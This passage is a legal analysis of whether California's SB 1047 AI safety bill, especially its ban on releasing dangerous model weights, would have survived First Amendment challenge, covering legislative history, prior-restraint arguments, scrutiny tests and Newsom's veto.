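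Opponents could more naturally object to the duty to write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy as compelled speech, because a company uses that document to explain itself to others. But courts do not strike down every such duty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reported on a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a different California law, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal held that the law probably did not violate the First Amendment. He ruled only on what a company must disclose about its training and did not decide whether it has a right to train.

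## Did the bill regulate conduct, as its author said, or publication?

SB 1047 mostly regulated conduct, but one clause would have forbidden a developer to publish the weights of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Senator Wiener and the Assembly's privacy committee defended the bill partly by denying that it set up a licensing system. They were right about the final text, but a law can limit publication without requiring a licence.

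### What Wiener and the committees replied

In his letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz of 1 July 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener wrote that developers would not need "permission or a license from the government to train or release a model". He said they would have to evaluate a model's safety before releasing it and take other basic precautions, much as the large AI companies had already promised the White House. He denied that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases.

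Wiener answered only half of Y Combinator's complaint about open source, which was that the shutdown duty and the safety evaluation could together amount to a ban. He replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models a developer controlled, and that open-source developers would get a seat on a new state board. He did not explain how a company could satisfy the safety evaluation for a model that anyone could modify.

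Wiener made a similar argument to Representative Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated 11 August. He contrasted the bill with "licensing or pre-clearance", which he noted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to Congress. He wrote that SB 1047 would require developers to test their largest models for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to mitigate any they found. He did not mention that the bill would forbid a release if those steps were not enough.

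Neither letter mentions the First Amendment, *Bernstein* or free speech. Wiener described duties that most people would call conduct, but he did not contrast conduct with speech. He was answering people who had accused him of licensing AI, banning open source and threatening programmers with prison.

The committees did not take up the speech argument either. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a 2 April hearing, quoted opponents at length on unworkable certifications, unfairness to new companies and conflict with federal policy, but did not discuss free speech. Neither did the commentary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for the 18 June hearing. Staff wrote further analyses for other Assembly committees and for the floor votes, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill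 1047* (2024), so someone may have answered the claim elsewhere in the legislative record.

Wiener's letter to Lofgren did contain material for an answer, because it listed other AI bills then before the legislature. One would have banned deceptively altered media in campaign advertisements, and another would have made large platforms block or label deceptive election content. Officials enforcing those bills would have had to look at what an advertisement or post conveyed, whereas the attorney general, in enforcing SB 1047, would have had to ask what a model could do or help someone do.

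### The rebuttal from outside scholars

The legal rebuttal came from Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who disagreed among themselves about whether the bill was good policy. They argued that weights are not expression, and that the bill restricted the transmission of weights "because of what they do", which was to enable dangerous capabilities. They added that courts had repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive than weights.

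They compared the bill to a ban on outdoor burning in a dry year. Such a ban may stop protesters from burning effigies, but its purpose is to prevent wildfires, and it also applies to campers. They argued that California could similarly require experts to try to get a model to design a new bioweapon. If the model did so and the developer could not prevent it, the developer might have to shelve the model until safety research improved. They thought the First Amendment would permit that.

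The comparison to a ban on lighting fires fits the bill's testing and security duties better than its limit on release. A protester who cannot light a fire can still express the same message with a sign, but a researcher who needs other people to examine a particular set of weights to make a point may have no good substitute for publishing them. The comparison is still fair for most developers, because they release models for people to use.

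Salib and colleagues were also more candid than Wiener about open release. They were writing about an earlier version of the bill, which required a developer that could not certify a model as safe to take precautions against misuse. A developer probably could not do this after publishing the weights, so Salib and colleagues accepted that the bill "does restrict some open sourcing". Three weeks later, Wiener wrote that the bill did "nothing to stifle the power of open source model development".

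### What supports the conduct reading

Most of the final bill would have applied in the same way to a company that never published anything. Besides the assessment and safeguards before a release, the bill would have required a developer to keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care so that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to the model.

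These duties applied even if a company never released its model and used it only in its own business, for instance to design drugs or trade shares. The ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk also covered such use. Legislators who wanted to suppress publication would have had little reason to include private use.

Changes to the bill made the shutdown duty much easier to defend. The April draft defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying that this person had to be the developer. Read literally, the duty required a developer to be able to stop copies on strangers' computers, which is impossible after an open release. Only a developer whose model qualified for an exemption would have avoided this problem.

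Wiener said he had never intended to require developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear". The final definition covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A copy that someone else had downloaded was a derivative outside the developer's control, so the developer did not need to be able to shut it down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer could also build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran the model, so the published model would not need a kill switch.

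The exclusion for public information also helps the bill's defenders, because it allowed a model to repeat what was in a library or on a popular website. Earlier drafts had a broader exclusion, which covered any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. The Assembly committee objected that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the maker could just as easily have picked up a knife.

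The committee replaced it with an exclusion for "publicly accessible" information, and legislators narrowed that exclusion again in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the August change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that if a model expertly combined obscure virology papers and so helped someone make and release a bioweapon, the result would still count as a critical harm, even though the papers were public.

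Calvin's example also shows a weakness in the argument that the bill regulated conduct. Books and teachers also explain scattered research, and the danger in his example comes from what a person learns. The argument is stronger for a model that carries out a cyberattack itself than for one that gives someone "precise instructions" for an attack. The bill's definition of critical harm covered both.

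### The ban on releasing a dangerous model

Section 22603(c) is the main evidence that the bill regulated publication. It prohibited a developer from making a covered model or derivative available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use" if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Publishing weights for anyone to download makes a model available for public use, so the ban covered it. The section made no exception for open or free-of-charge releases.

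The ban on releasing dangerous models was clearer in the final bill than in the spring drafts, which required developers to "refrain" from releasing them. The Senate Judiciary Committee had read "refrain" as a prohibition, but the Assembly committee thought it might only require developers to try their best, so it changed the wording to "shall not." The Assembly committee also assured readers, correctly, that the bill did not create a licensing regime, even with this ban.

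The ban applied the same terms to open and closed developers, but it would have been harder on open ones. A company that keeps its weights private might reduce the risk to a reasonable level by monitoring and blocking users, which a developer cannot do after an open release. The ban might therefore have allowed a developer to offer a model through a website but not to publish it.

That difference alone does not show that legislators were targeting speech. A dangerous-dog law can burden owners without fences more than others and still be a law about dogs. The comparison fails only if open release is expressive in a way that selling access is not, which some researchers could show but few companies could.

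The ban was narrower than the encryption controls that Bernstein challenged, which officials had at first applied even to his mathematical paper. SB 1047 restricted models, so a developer that had to keep its weights private could still have published the source code of its training script, papers about its methods and most of what it had learned from its tests. It could probably also have let a few outside researchers examine the weights under controlled conditions, because the bill allowed reasonable evaluation and limited only commercial and public availability.

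The California Legislature also made the bill's provisions severable, so if a court had struck down one, the others would have stayed in force as long as they could work without it. A developer that defeated the release ban on First Amendment grounds would probably still have had to test its models, secure them against theft and hire auditors.

### Was the bill a prior restraint?

Chamber of Progress called the bill a prior restraint on the creation of code. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court used the term for orders by officials or judges that forbid expression in advance. A law that forbids something and lets the state sue violators is usually not a prior restraint in this sense, because otherwise every law against obscene films would be one.

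Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), so the charge that it regulated publication fits some versions better than others. The table compares three of them.

| Version | What the developer had to file or obtain | When | What the attorney general could ask a court to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | A certification, under penalty of perjury, that the model was safe, if the developer could make one | Before training, or after testing and no later than 30 days after release | Stop a violation, shut down the model or delete its weights, but only after harm or an imminent risk |
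| Amendments put to the Assembly committee on 18 June | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor; also the developer's own certification, under penalty of perjury | The auditor's certificate before release; the developer's within 30 days after | Much the same as in March |
| Final bill | A signed statement of compliance | Within 30 days after first use or release | Issue an injunction, with no stated requirement of harm; impose fines only for harm or imminent risk |

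The March version looked most like a licensing system at first sight. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, which the bill called a "positive safety determination". If it could, it had to certify this to the new Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. Business groups complained of a "catch-22", because a developer could not test a model without training it and, as they read the bill, could not train it without certifying that it was safe.

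The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that they had misread the bill. A developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination, and the committee expected that most could not do so before training. Those developers could still train their models if they adopted safeguards, and could later release them unless an unreasonable risk remained. The division would review certifications, but developers did not have to wait for approval. In April legislators made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption".

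The threat of perjury did not turn certification into a licence. Chamber of Progress pointed out that perjury can bring up to four years in prison in California, but the crime requires a deliberate lie. Wiener wrote that a wrong prediction about a model would not be perjury. The penalty therefore applied to lying to the state about a model, not to publishing one. A nervous executive might still have delayed a release because of the penalty.

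Salib and colleagues imagined a version of the bill that might have failed in court, in which California rejected every developer's safety certification without reading it. Certification would then have worked like a licence that officials could refuse for any reason, which was close to what the *Bernstein* panel objected to. But officials would have needed the power to block a release by rejecting a certification, and the Senate committee described no such power.

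The bill came closest to licensing in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption and proposed that, from 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The Frontier Model Division would have accredited the auditors and set the accreditation standards. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to a transcript from CalMatters.

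An opponent could reasonably have called this licensing by proxy. A private auditor would have checked the developer's safety work rather than its opinions, but the developer could not have published the weights without a certificate. The clause also gave the auditor no deadline. If a court had treated weights as speech, it might well have required the safeguards in *Freedman*.

The bill no longer contained the requirement when it passed. Under the final version, auditors would have checked compliance once a year, and a release would not have depended on their findings. Developers would have filed statements of compliance instead of certifications under penalty of perjury. A senior executive would have had to sign each statement, which would have described the critical harms the model might cause and how the signer had checked that the company was complying.

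The first statement was due within 30 days after the developer released the model or first used it for something other than training, testing or legal compliance. If a company used a model internally for several months before releasing it, the statement would have been due before the release. But the attorney general had no power to approve or reject it. Calling the final bill a "prior restraint" was therefore wrong if the term meant a licence.

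### Injunctions and self-censorship

An injunction is a better basis for the prior-restraint charge. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down a scandalous newspaper as a public nuisance, because barring future issues was a form of censorship. If model weights were speech, an order forbidding a company to publish them would raise a similar problem.

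In August, legislators narrowed the bill's fines but removed an express limit on injunctions. Under earlier versions, a judge could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The final bill kept that condition for fines but let the attorney general seek an injunction for any violation. Calvin said the change brought the bill closer to ordinary California law, under which a judge grants an injunction only if a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. He called that bar "high but reachable". Legislators also removed shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies, although a judge could still have granted "any other relief" that seemed appropriate.

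The attorney general might have learned of a planned release in time to sue. The bill gave the office access to a developer's full safety protocol on request, and it protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general would also have had a strong reason to act early against an open release, because once people have downloaded the weights, an injunction against the developer cannot get them back. Developers planning open releases, who had the best claim to be publishing something, were therefore the most likely to face an order before publication.

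Such a case would still have differed from *Bernstein*, where the plaintiff needed the government's permission before publishing. Under the bill, the developer could have gone ahead until the attorney general sued and persuaded a judge to intervene. But a judge can issue a temporary order quickly and on limited evidence, so the bill left some risk that the state would delay a lawful release.

Even without an order, a cautious developer might have kept a model private that a court would have allowed it to release. The bill forbade "unreasonable" risks without defining them. It listed factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, such as how its safety protocol compared with those of similar companies, but none for deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. State guidance on preventing such risks was not due until January 2027, a year after fines could begin.

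Wiener partly answered this in his July letter, where he pointed out that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whatever the model cost. Companies therefore already had a reason to hold back risky models, yet few people say this makes tort law a restriction on speech. But he went too far in writing that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". Under the final bill, the attorney general could seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and a fine required only some injury, property damage, theft or imminent danger.

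Self-censorship matters under the First Amendment only if what people hold back is speech. A company that withholds a drug because it fears a lawsuit has no free speech complaint. The vague standard would therefore have strengthened a developer's case only if the developer had already shown that publishing its weights was expressive.

The duty to publish a redacted safety protocol and redacted audit reports raises a separate objection about compelled speech, which does not depend on whether model weights are expression. Legislators added this duty in August. Until then, the bill would have required developers to send their protocols to the Frontier Model Division but not to publish them. An opponent could therefore have defeated either the publication duty or the release ban and still had to obey the other.

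### An open model with $150 million of training compute

Suppose a company plans to train a language model and publish its weights. Training will take more than 10^26 operations and $150 million of computing at average cloud prices. Both figures are above the bill's thresholds, so this is a covered model. The company meets the bill's pre-training duties, which include writing a protocol explaining how it will test for dangers that other people could create by modifying the model.

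After training, the company has to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. Because it plans to publish the weights, it has to test both how often the model refuses dangerous questions and what happens when someone fine-tunes those refusals away. Suppose its testers do this, and the altered model gives a novice detailed help with growing and spreading a dangerous virus, including steps that an ordinary person could not reasonably find elsewhere.

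The company must now take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. It could remove some of the virology papers from the training data and retrain the model, or try to remove what the existing model learned from them. It could also offer the model only through its own servers and block requests about viruses there, which might make the model safe enough to sell but would not help with an open release.

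The company then decides whether an unreasonable risk remains. If it reasonably concludes that the new safeguards work, it can publish the weights immediately, without anyone's approval. It must send its statement of compliance to the attorney general within 30 days of publishing. If an unreasonable risk remains, it must not publish the weights, although it can keep testing and improving the model.

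The California Legislature capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and the fine for a later violation at 30%. For this model, the limits would be $15 million and $45 million.

| What the company does | What happens next | Likely result under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tests carefully, fixes the problem and publishes | Nobody comes to harm | No violation |
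| Finds a serious risk it cannot fix and keeps the weights private | It continues its research | No violation |
| Publishes without testing | No harm and no imminent danger | A violation but no fine; the attorney general could still seek an injunction |
| Publishes without testing | Someone uses the model to make a weapon that the tests would have led the company to prevent, and people die | A fine of up to $15 million, plus damages |
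| Commits a later violation with the same model | The violation again causes harm | A fine of up to $45 million, plus damages |

The violation itself had to cause the harm or create the imminent danger. If the company skipped its tests and a user then did something that no reasonable test would have predicted, the attorney general would have struggled to win a fine. Damages had no cap like the one on the fine and could have been much larger, since one kind of critical harm began at $500 million of damage.

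The bill was less clear about a company that tested carefully but misjudged the danger. Most of its duties required only reasonable care, but section 22603(c) forbade a release "if there is an unreasonable risk" and did not mention what the developer knew. The attorney general could have argued that an honest mistake still broke that rule. The company would have answered that a risk is not unreasonable if careful experts could not have found it.

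Another difficulty was that the bill's definition of a derivative, read literally, left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake, because removing safeguards usually costs far less. The attorney general could still have argued that the original model "materially enabled" whatever the altered copy did.

In this example, the bill prevents the company from publishing the weights only if a serious risk remains after the company has tried to reduce it. The company could still publish a paper explaining how it trained the model and why it was keeping the weights private. To challenge the ban as a limit on speech, it would have to show that the weights would communicate something the paper could not.

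## Which constitutional test would a court have applied?

A court would most likely have applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model, and would probably have upheld the ban. The main uncertainty is that the bill covered some harms a model helps cause by giving people information. A court that focused on those harms might have applied strict scrutiny instead.

The ban is in section 22603(c), the release clause. The constitutional test would have depended on how the court viewed the model weights and why it thought the state was restricting them.

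| What the court decides about the weights | Test | Likely result for the release clause |
|---|---|---|
| They are not expression, and restricting them burdens nobody else's speech | Rational-basis review | Valid |
| They are a tool that people use for expression | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably valid |
| They are expression, but the state restricts them for what they make a computer do | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably valid |
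| They are expression, and the state restricts them for their content | Strict scrutiny | Uncertain |

Under rational-basis review, it would not have mattered that the cost threshold was crude or that a cheaper model might be just as dangerous.

But even the bill's academic defenders did not rely on that test. Salib and colleagues thought that weights almost never express anything, but they accepted that people use models to express themselves and that listeners have rights too, so they applied intermediate scrutiny to the bill. This was prudent because a court could reject a developer's claim about its weights and still hear a claim from the model's users.

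### How the O'Brien test works

The usual form of intermediate scrutiny for partly expressive conduct comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). In 1966, David Paul O'Brien burned his draft registration card on the steps of a Boston courthouse, and he later told the jury that he wanted to win others over to his antiwar beliefs. The year before, Congress had made it a crime to knowingly destroy a card. An appeals court held that the new law singled out protesters, since men already had to carry their cards, but the Supreme Court upheld the law and reinstated O'Brien's sentence.

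Chief Justice Earl Warren began with the law itself. It applied to a man who burned his card alone at home as well as to one who burned it before a crowd, so Warren compared it to a ban on destroying driving licences. He doubted that an act becomes speech whenever someone means something by it. But he assumed that O'Brien's protest was expressive enough to raise a First Amendment issue, and asked four questions:

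1. Does the government have the constitutional power to make this rule?
2. Does the rule further an important or substantial interest?
3. Is that interest unrelated to suppressing free expression?
4. Is the incidental restriction on expression no greater than the interest requires?

The government must meet all four parts of the O'Brien test. In O'Brien, Congress had the power to raise armies, and draft cards helped it do so. A card proved that a man had registered, gave the address of his local draft board, and reminded him to report a change of address. None of these functions concerned opinions about the war. Chief Justice Warren could think of no more precise way to keep the cards available than a ban on destroying them.

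O'Brien also argued that Congress had passed the law to silence protesters. The committees did complain in their reports of "defiant" card burning, but Warren refused to strike down an otherwise valid law because of what a few legislators had said. An opponent of SB 1047 would therefore have gained little by showing that a legislator disliked open-source AI.

However, Warren set a limit that would have helped the bill's opponents. He distinguished O'Brien's case from cases where the government regulates conduct partly because it thinks the message is harmful. His example was a law the Court had struck down in 1931, California's ban on displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organised government.

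Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result, but he would still have considered a First Amendment claim if a rule that met all four conditions completely prevented a speaker from reaching a significant audience. O'Brien could easily have protested in other ways, but a researcher who needed others to examine her model's weights might have relied on Harlan's reservation.

### Why calling a rule "conduct" does not settle the matter

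The government relied on *O'Brien* in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) and lost that part of the argument. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations. The United States had designated the PKK a terrorist organisation, so the government said the teaching would be a crime under the federal ban on "material support".

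The Court agreed that the ban mostly concerned conduct, such as supplying money or weapons. But these plaintiffs would have broken the law by communicating a message, so the Court applied a stricter test than the one in *O'Brien*. The government still won, six votes to three, because the majority accepted that even training in peaceful activities could help a terrorist group.

Vermont made a similar argument before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). The state had barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing, and it argued that selling data was conduct. An appeals court considering a similar law had compared such data to beef jerky. The Supreme Court rejected Vermont's argument, largely because the state let others, such as researchers, use the same records. Vermont's legislators had also written that the marketers'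 goals often conflicted with the state's.

The U.S. Supreme Court has confirmed that the First Amendment allows laws aimed at commerce or conduct to burden speech incidentally. For example, a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

Unlike the Vermont law struck down in *Sorrell*, SB 1047 did not exempt favoured groups from its limits on publishing dangerous models. In the bill's findings, the California Legislature cited the threat of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks and did not object to anyone's opinions. *Sorrell* would have helped opponents argue that the bill regulated speech rather than conduct, but it would not have shown that the release clause targeted a message.

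In the 2026 case about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a law can burden speech without facing strict scrutiny if it restricts the speech only because the speech is integral to unlawful conduct. A law can also avoid strict scrutiny if it restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content, as a ban on outdoor fires does when it stops someone from burning a flag. A law does not qualify for either exception merely because it mostly addresses conduct.

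This resembles Salib and colleagues' comparison of SB 1047 to a ban on outdoor burning. But it also means that to defend the release clause, California would have had to show that its reasons for restricting releases were unrelated to content. Pointing to the bill's many rules about security and testing would not have been enough.

### The case that the bill would survive

California would have had little trouble meeting the first requirement of the *O'Brien* test, because states have broad power to protect public safety. The second requirement is that the law further an important or substantial government interest. Salib and colleagues noted that the Supreme Court had treated preventing petty crime and preserving access to broadcast television as substantial interests, and preventing mass casualties is at least as important.

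California would have had a harder time showing that the danger was real. In June 2024 nobody knew of a model that the bill would have covered, so the state would have had to rely on tests of smaller models and on expert forecasts. Salib and colleagues said little about this. A court might also have asked how much good a state law would do if someone could publish a similar model elsewhere.

The third question is whether California's interest was unrelated to suppressing expression. Salib and colleagues thought it was unrelated, because the bill restricted models based on what they enabled people to do. This is the point their critics dispute.

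On the fourth question, Salib and colleagues argued that the bill was well tailored because it concerned only extremely hazardous capabilities. The final release clause supports their argument, since it left developers free to publish papers and continue their own research.

Salib and colleagues also imagined California deliberately setting safety standards so high that nobody could meet them. They argued that neither these standards nor a policy of officials rejecting every safety certification unread would be well tailored to preventing catastrophes.

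The final bill reduced but did not eliminate the risk of an impossible standard. If the attorney general had treated every safeguard that fine-tuning could remove as an unreasonable risk, regardless of what the model could do without it, the clause would have come close to banning open release. A developer could then have argued that the state was restricting much more than it needed to. That argument would have been much weaker if the state had shown that a particular model became dangerous without its safeguards.

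The duties that applied before training were easier to defend because they mostly limited how a developer trained a model, not which models it could train. Even if a court had treated training as a step in producing speech, these duties would probably have passed intermediate scrutiny. The ban on starting some training runs, which legislators removed from the bill, would have been harder to justify.

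The duty to publish a safety protocol might have faced a separate test. Courts are more lenient towards laws that make companies disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Colorado case. A developer could have argued that its assessment of catastrophic risks is controversial and not commercial speech.

Salib and colleagues also argued that even if weights or outputs were expressive, dangerous capabilities would almost certainly fall into a category of speech that the government may restrict, such as speech integral to crime or speech that helps foreign terrorists. This seems too confident. The ban in *Holder* covered only people who knowingly worked with or for a terrorist group, and it did not restrict independent advocacy. A company that publishes weights for everyone is not working with a particular criminal, even if some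 criminals will download them.

### The case for strict scrutiny

Paradis argued in Lawfare that laws targeting the "size, development, and dissemination" of language models should have to survive strict scrutiny. He accepted intermediate scrutiny for most algorithms because they are instructions, and courts have applied *O'Brien* to limits on distributing instructions for evading tax or making illegal drugs. But he thought a language model's weights are different because they represent speech.

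Paradis therefore compares a law about the size or design of language models to a law about the resolution of images or the tone of music, which would restrict speech even if it did not target a particular picture or song.

Paradis, however, goes from the claim that weights are speech to strict scrutiny without showing that the release clause depended on content. Even if weights are speech, a rule about them is not necessarily content-based. A volume limit at a park bandshell, for example, restricts music but faces only intermediate scrutiny. SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and cost were similar in that they applied regardless of what a model had learned.

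Paradis's view of instructions creates another difficulty. He wrote that existing case law would support laws forbidding AI systems to give instructions for making drugs or arranging murders, and instructions for weapons and cyberattacks were among the bill's main concerns. He could answer that California should have regulated those instructions rather than the model. But a company cannot control the instructions that other people get from a model once it has published the weights.

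Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, identified a better route to strict scrutiny. They analysed a possible federal approval system for AI models that would require developers to pass safety tests. Mark and Scher thought there was a "legitimate chance" that a court would find this requirement content-based, because many of the tests examine the text a model generates.

The same objection would apply to parts of SB 1047. Suppose a tester asks a model for help growing a dangerous virus and then for help baking bread. Of the two, only a good answer about the virus could make the model unlawful to release. Because the tester has to consider what the answers are about, a developer could argue that the law discriminates by content.

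But a law is not necessarily content-based just because applying it requires examining content. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court approved a more lenient test for rules that treated signs differently depending on whether they advertised something on the same premises. An official had to read a sign to know which rule applied, but only to determine where the advertised business was. California could have argued that a tester likewise reads a model's answers only to measure what the model enables people to do.

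Mark and Scher also noted that courts have often upheld restrictions on software as content-neutral. In one case, an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions argued that code is speech, but a federal court refused to dismiss the charges.

### What a model does and what it says

The choice between intermediate and strict scrutiny depends mainly on whether a rule about dangerous capabilities regulates a model's actions or the content of its output. SB 1047 covered both, since a critical harm could result from a cyberattack that a model carried out or from one carried out using its instructions.

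A model that breaks into a power company's network by itself is taking an action, and any text it produces along the way consists largely of commands to computers. The damage does not depend on persuading or informing anyone, so the state's reason for forbidding the model's release has little to do with expression. California should therefore have had to satisfy intermediate scrutiny at most.

A model that teaches a novice to make a biological weapon is harder to classify. The novice still has to make and use the weapon, but the model contributes instructions. *Holder* is relevant because the Court focused on the teaching the plaintiffs wanted to do rather than the label "material support". Warren's limit in *O'Brien* is relevant too, since California's concern would have arisen partly from information it considered harmful.

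Salib and colleagues would answer that a developer who publishes weights is supplying a tool that will produce instructions for making a weapon on request, rather than teaching anyone to make one. The developer may not know or endorse what the tool produces. On this view, the state can restrict the tool because of what it can do, just as it can restrict a machine that makes weapons.

This answer is persuasive against a developer who says that the weights express its own ideas, but less persuasive against users who want to receive the model's answers. The state would be keeping the model from those users partly because of what it might tell them. The bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information reduces this problem, because California was not trying to ban a whole subject such as virology.

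A court might therefore have applied intermediate scrutiny when the clause was used against a model that carries out attacks, and strict scrutiny when it was used against one that is dangerous only because of its advice. This distinction would be awkward in practice because the same model could do both, but a state that proved the danger of attacks would not also need to justify suppressing the advice.

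### How the release clause would fare under strict scrutiny

Strict scrutiny would not automatically have invalidated the clause. California clearly had a compelling interest in preventing mass casualties. Mark and Scher argued that *Holder* would help a government show such an interest, because the Court had not required proof that either terrorist group in that case was about to attack the United States. They also likened open release to material support, since either could give dangerous people resources they would otherwise lack.

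In *Holder*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave weight to the factual judgements of Congress and federal agencies because they had expertise in national security and foreign affairs. California's legislature would have had a weaker claim to such deference. A court might instead have followed *Brown*, in which the Supreme Court found California's studies of violent video games inadequate.

Opponents would also have argued that California had less restrictive options, such as punishing people who misused models or requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Neither would have been a complete substitute, because punishment comes too late to prevent a catastrophe and screening DNA orders does nothing about cyberattacks. But California would have had to show that such measures were inadequate.

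The cost threshold would also have been a problem under strict scrutiny, because judges become suspicious of a law that leaves much of the same danger unregulated. A developer could have published a model that cost $90 million to train even if it was more dangerous than one that cost $110 million. California could have answered that cost was a reasonable guide to capability in 2024 and that it did not want to burden small companies. That answer would easily have satisfied rational-basis review, but it is weaker when the state is restricting speech.

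An injunction against a particular release might have been even harder to justify. If weights were fully protected speech, a developer would have cited the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to justify such an order.

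The best precedent for California would have been *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the judge was right. Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. If a court had instead treated model weights as code regulated for its function, California could have relied on *Corley*, where an injunction against posting a program survived intermediate scrutiny.

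### Supreme Court decisions since mid-2024

Two decisions from 2025 would have improved California's chances of defending SB 1047. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law raised a First Amendment issue. They applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress's aim of stopping China from gathering data on some 170 million American users was unrelated to what those users were saying.

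A judge could have handled SB 1047 like the law in the TikTok case, by assuming that weights were expressive and upholding the release clause anyway. That case also shows that a law can pass intermediate scrutiny even if it might close a platform that millions of people use to speak.

But the reasoning in the TikTok case does not apply perfectly to SB 1047. Congress also feared that China would secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok, a concern more closely tied to content. The Court did not need to rely on that concern, because the evidence suggested that Congress would have passed the law to protect data alone. California would have had to argue similarly that it would have restricted releases because of what models could do, even without any concern about the information they gave people. The justices also stressed that their ruling, which concerned a foreign adversary, was narrow.

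In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the majority applied intermediate scrutiny to Texas's age checks, even though they covered websites because of their sexual content. Three dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny. A defender of SB 1047 could cite the majority to show that a law does not always face strict scrutiny just because applying it requires looking at content.

However, *Paxton* is less useful to California than the choice of test might suggest. The majority relied on the state's power to keep minors from material they have no right to see, and there is no equally well-established exception for all dangerous technical information. Adults in Texas could also still visit the websites after proving their age, whereas SB 1047's release clause could have kept a model's weights from the public entirely.

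The Colorado ruling improved the developers' chances, at least for models that are dangerous because of the advice they give. But Colorado had allowed counsellors to express one view but not another. SB 1047 did not favour a viewpoint about viruses or cyberattacks, so the ruling does not show that the release clause would have failed.

*Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, would have affected what kind of lawsuit a developer could win. Paradis relied on the opinion's discussion of editorial choices, but the Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of activities that the Florida and Texas social media laws covered. To defeat a whole law under the First Amendment, a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

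That would have been difficult for a trade association challenging all of SB 1047. The bill covered protein-design models, companies that used models only internally, and duties such as protecting weights from theft. Many of these applications of the bill had little or nothing to do with speech. Even a challenge to the release clause alone would have had to account for models that carry out cyberattacks and for companies that sell access without publishing weights.

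A developer would have had a better chance challenging the clause only as it applied to a particular model, as Chiles did with her own counselling. But it would have needed to show a credible threat that California would enforce the clause against it, and so might have had to tell the court that its model was dangerous enough for the state to want to stop the release.

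## Did the speech argument affect the veto, and how has it fared since?

There is no evidence that the speech argument influenced Newsom's veto. Since then, no court appears to have decided whether training or releasing an AI model is speech, partly because the states that later passed AI safety laws left out any ban on release. The federal government came closer to creating a test case in June 2026, when it required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models, but Anthropic did not sue.

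### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he thought could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not account for how people used a model, such as whether they relied on it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data, so a large model doing something trivial would have faced the same strict rules as one doing something risky. He wanted any regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he did not think SB 1047 was.

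In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention the First Amendment, free speech, computer code or open release. He came closest when he credited California's success in AI partly to its "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom", but he was praising the state, not objecting to the bill.

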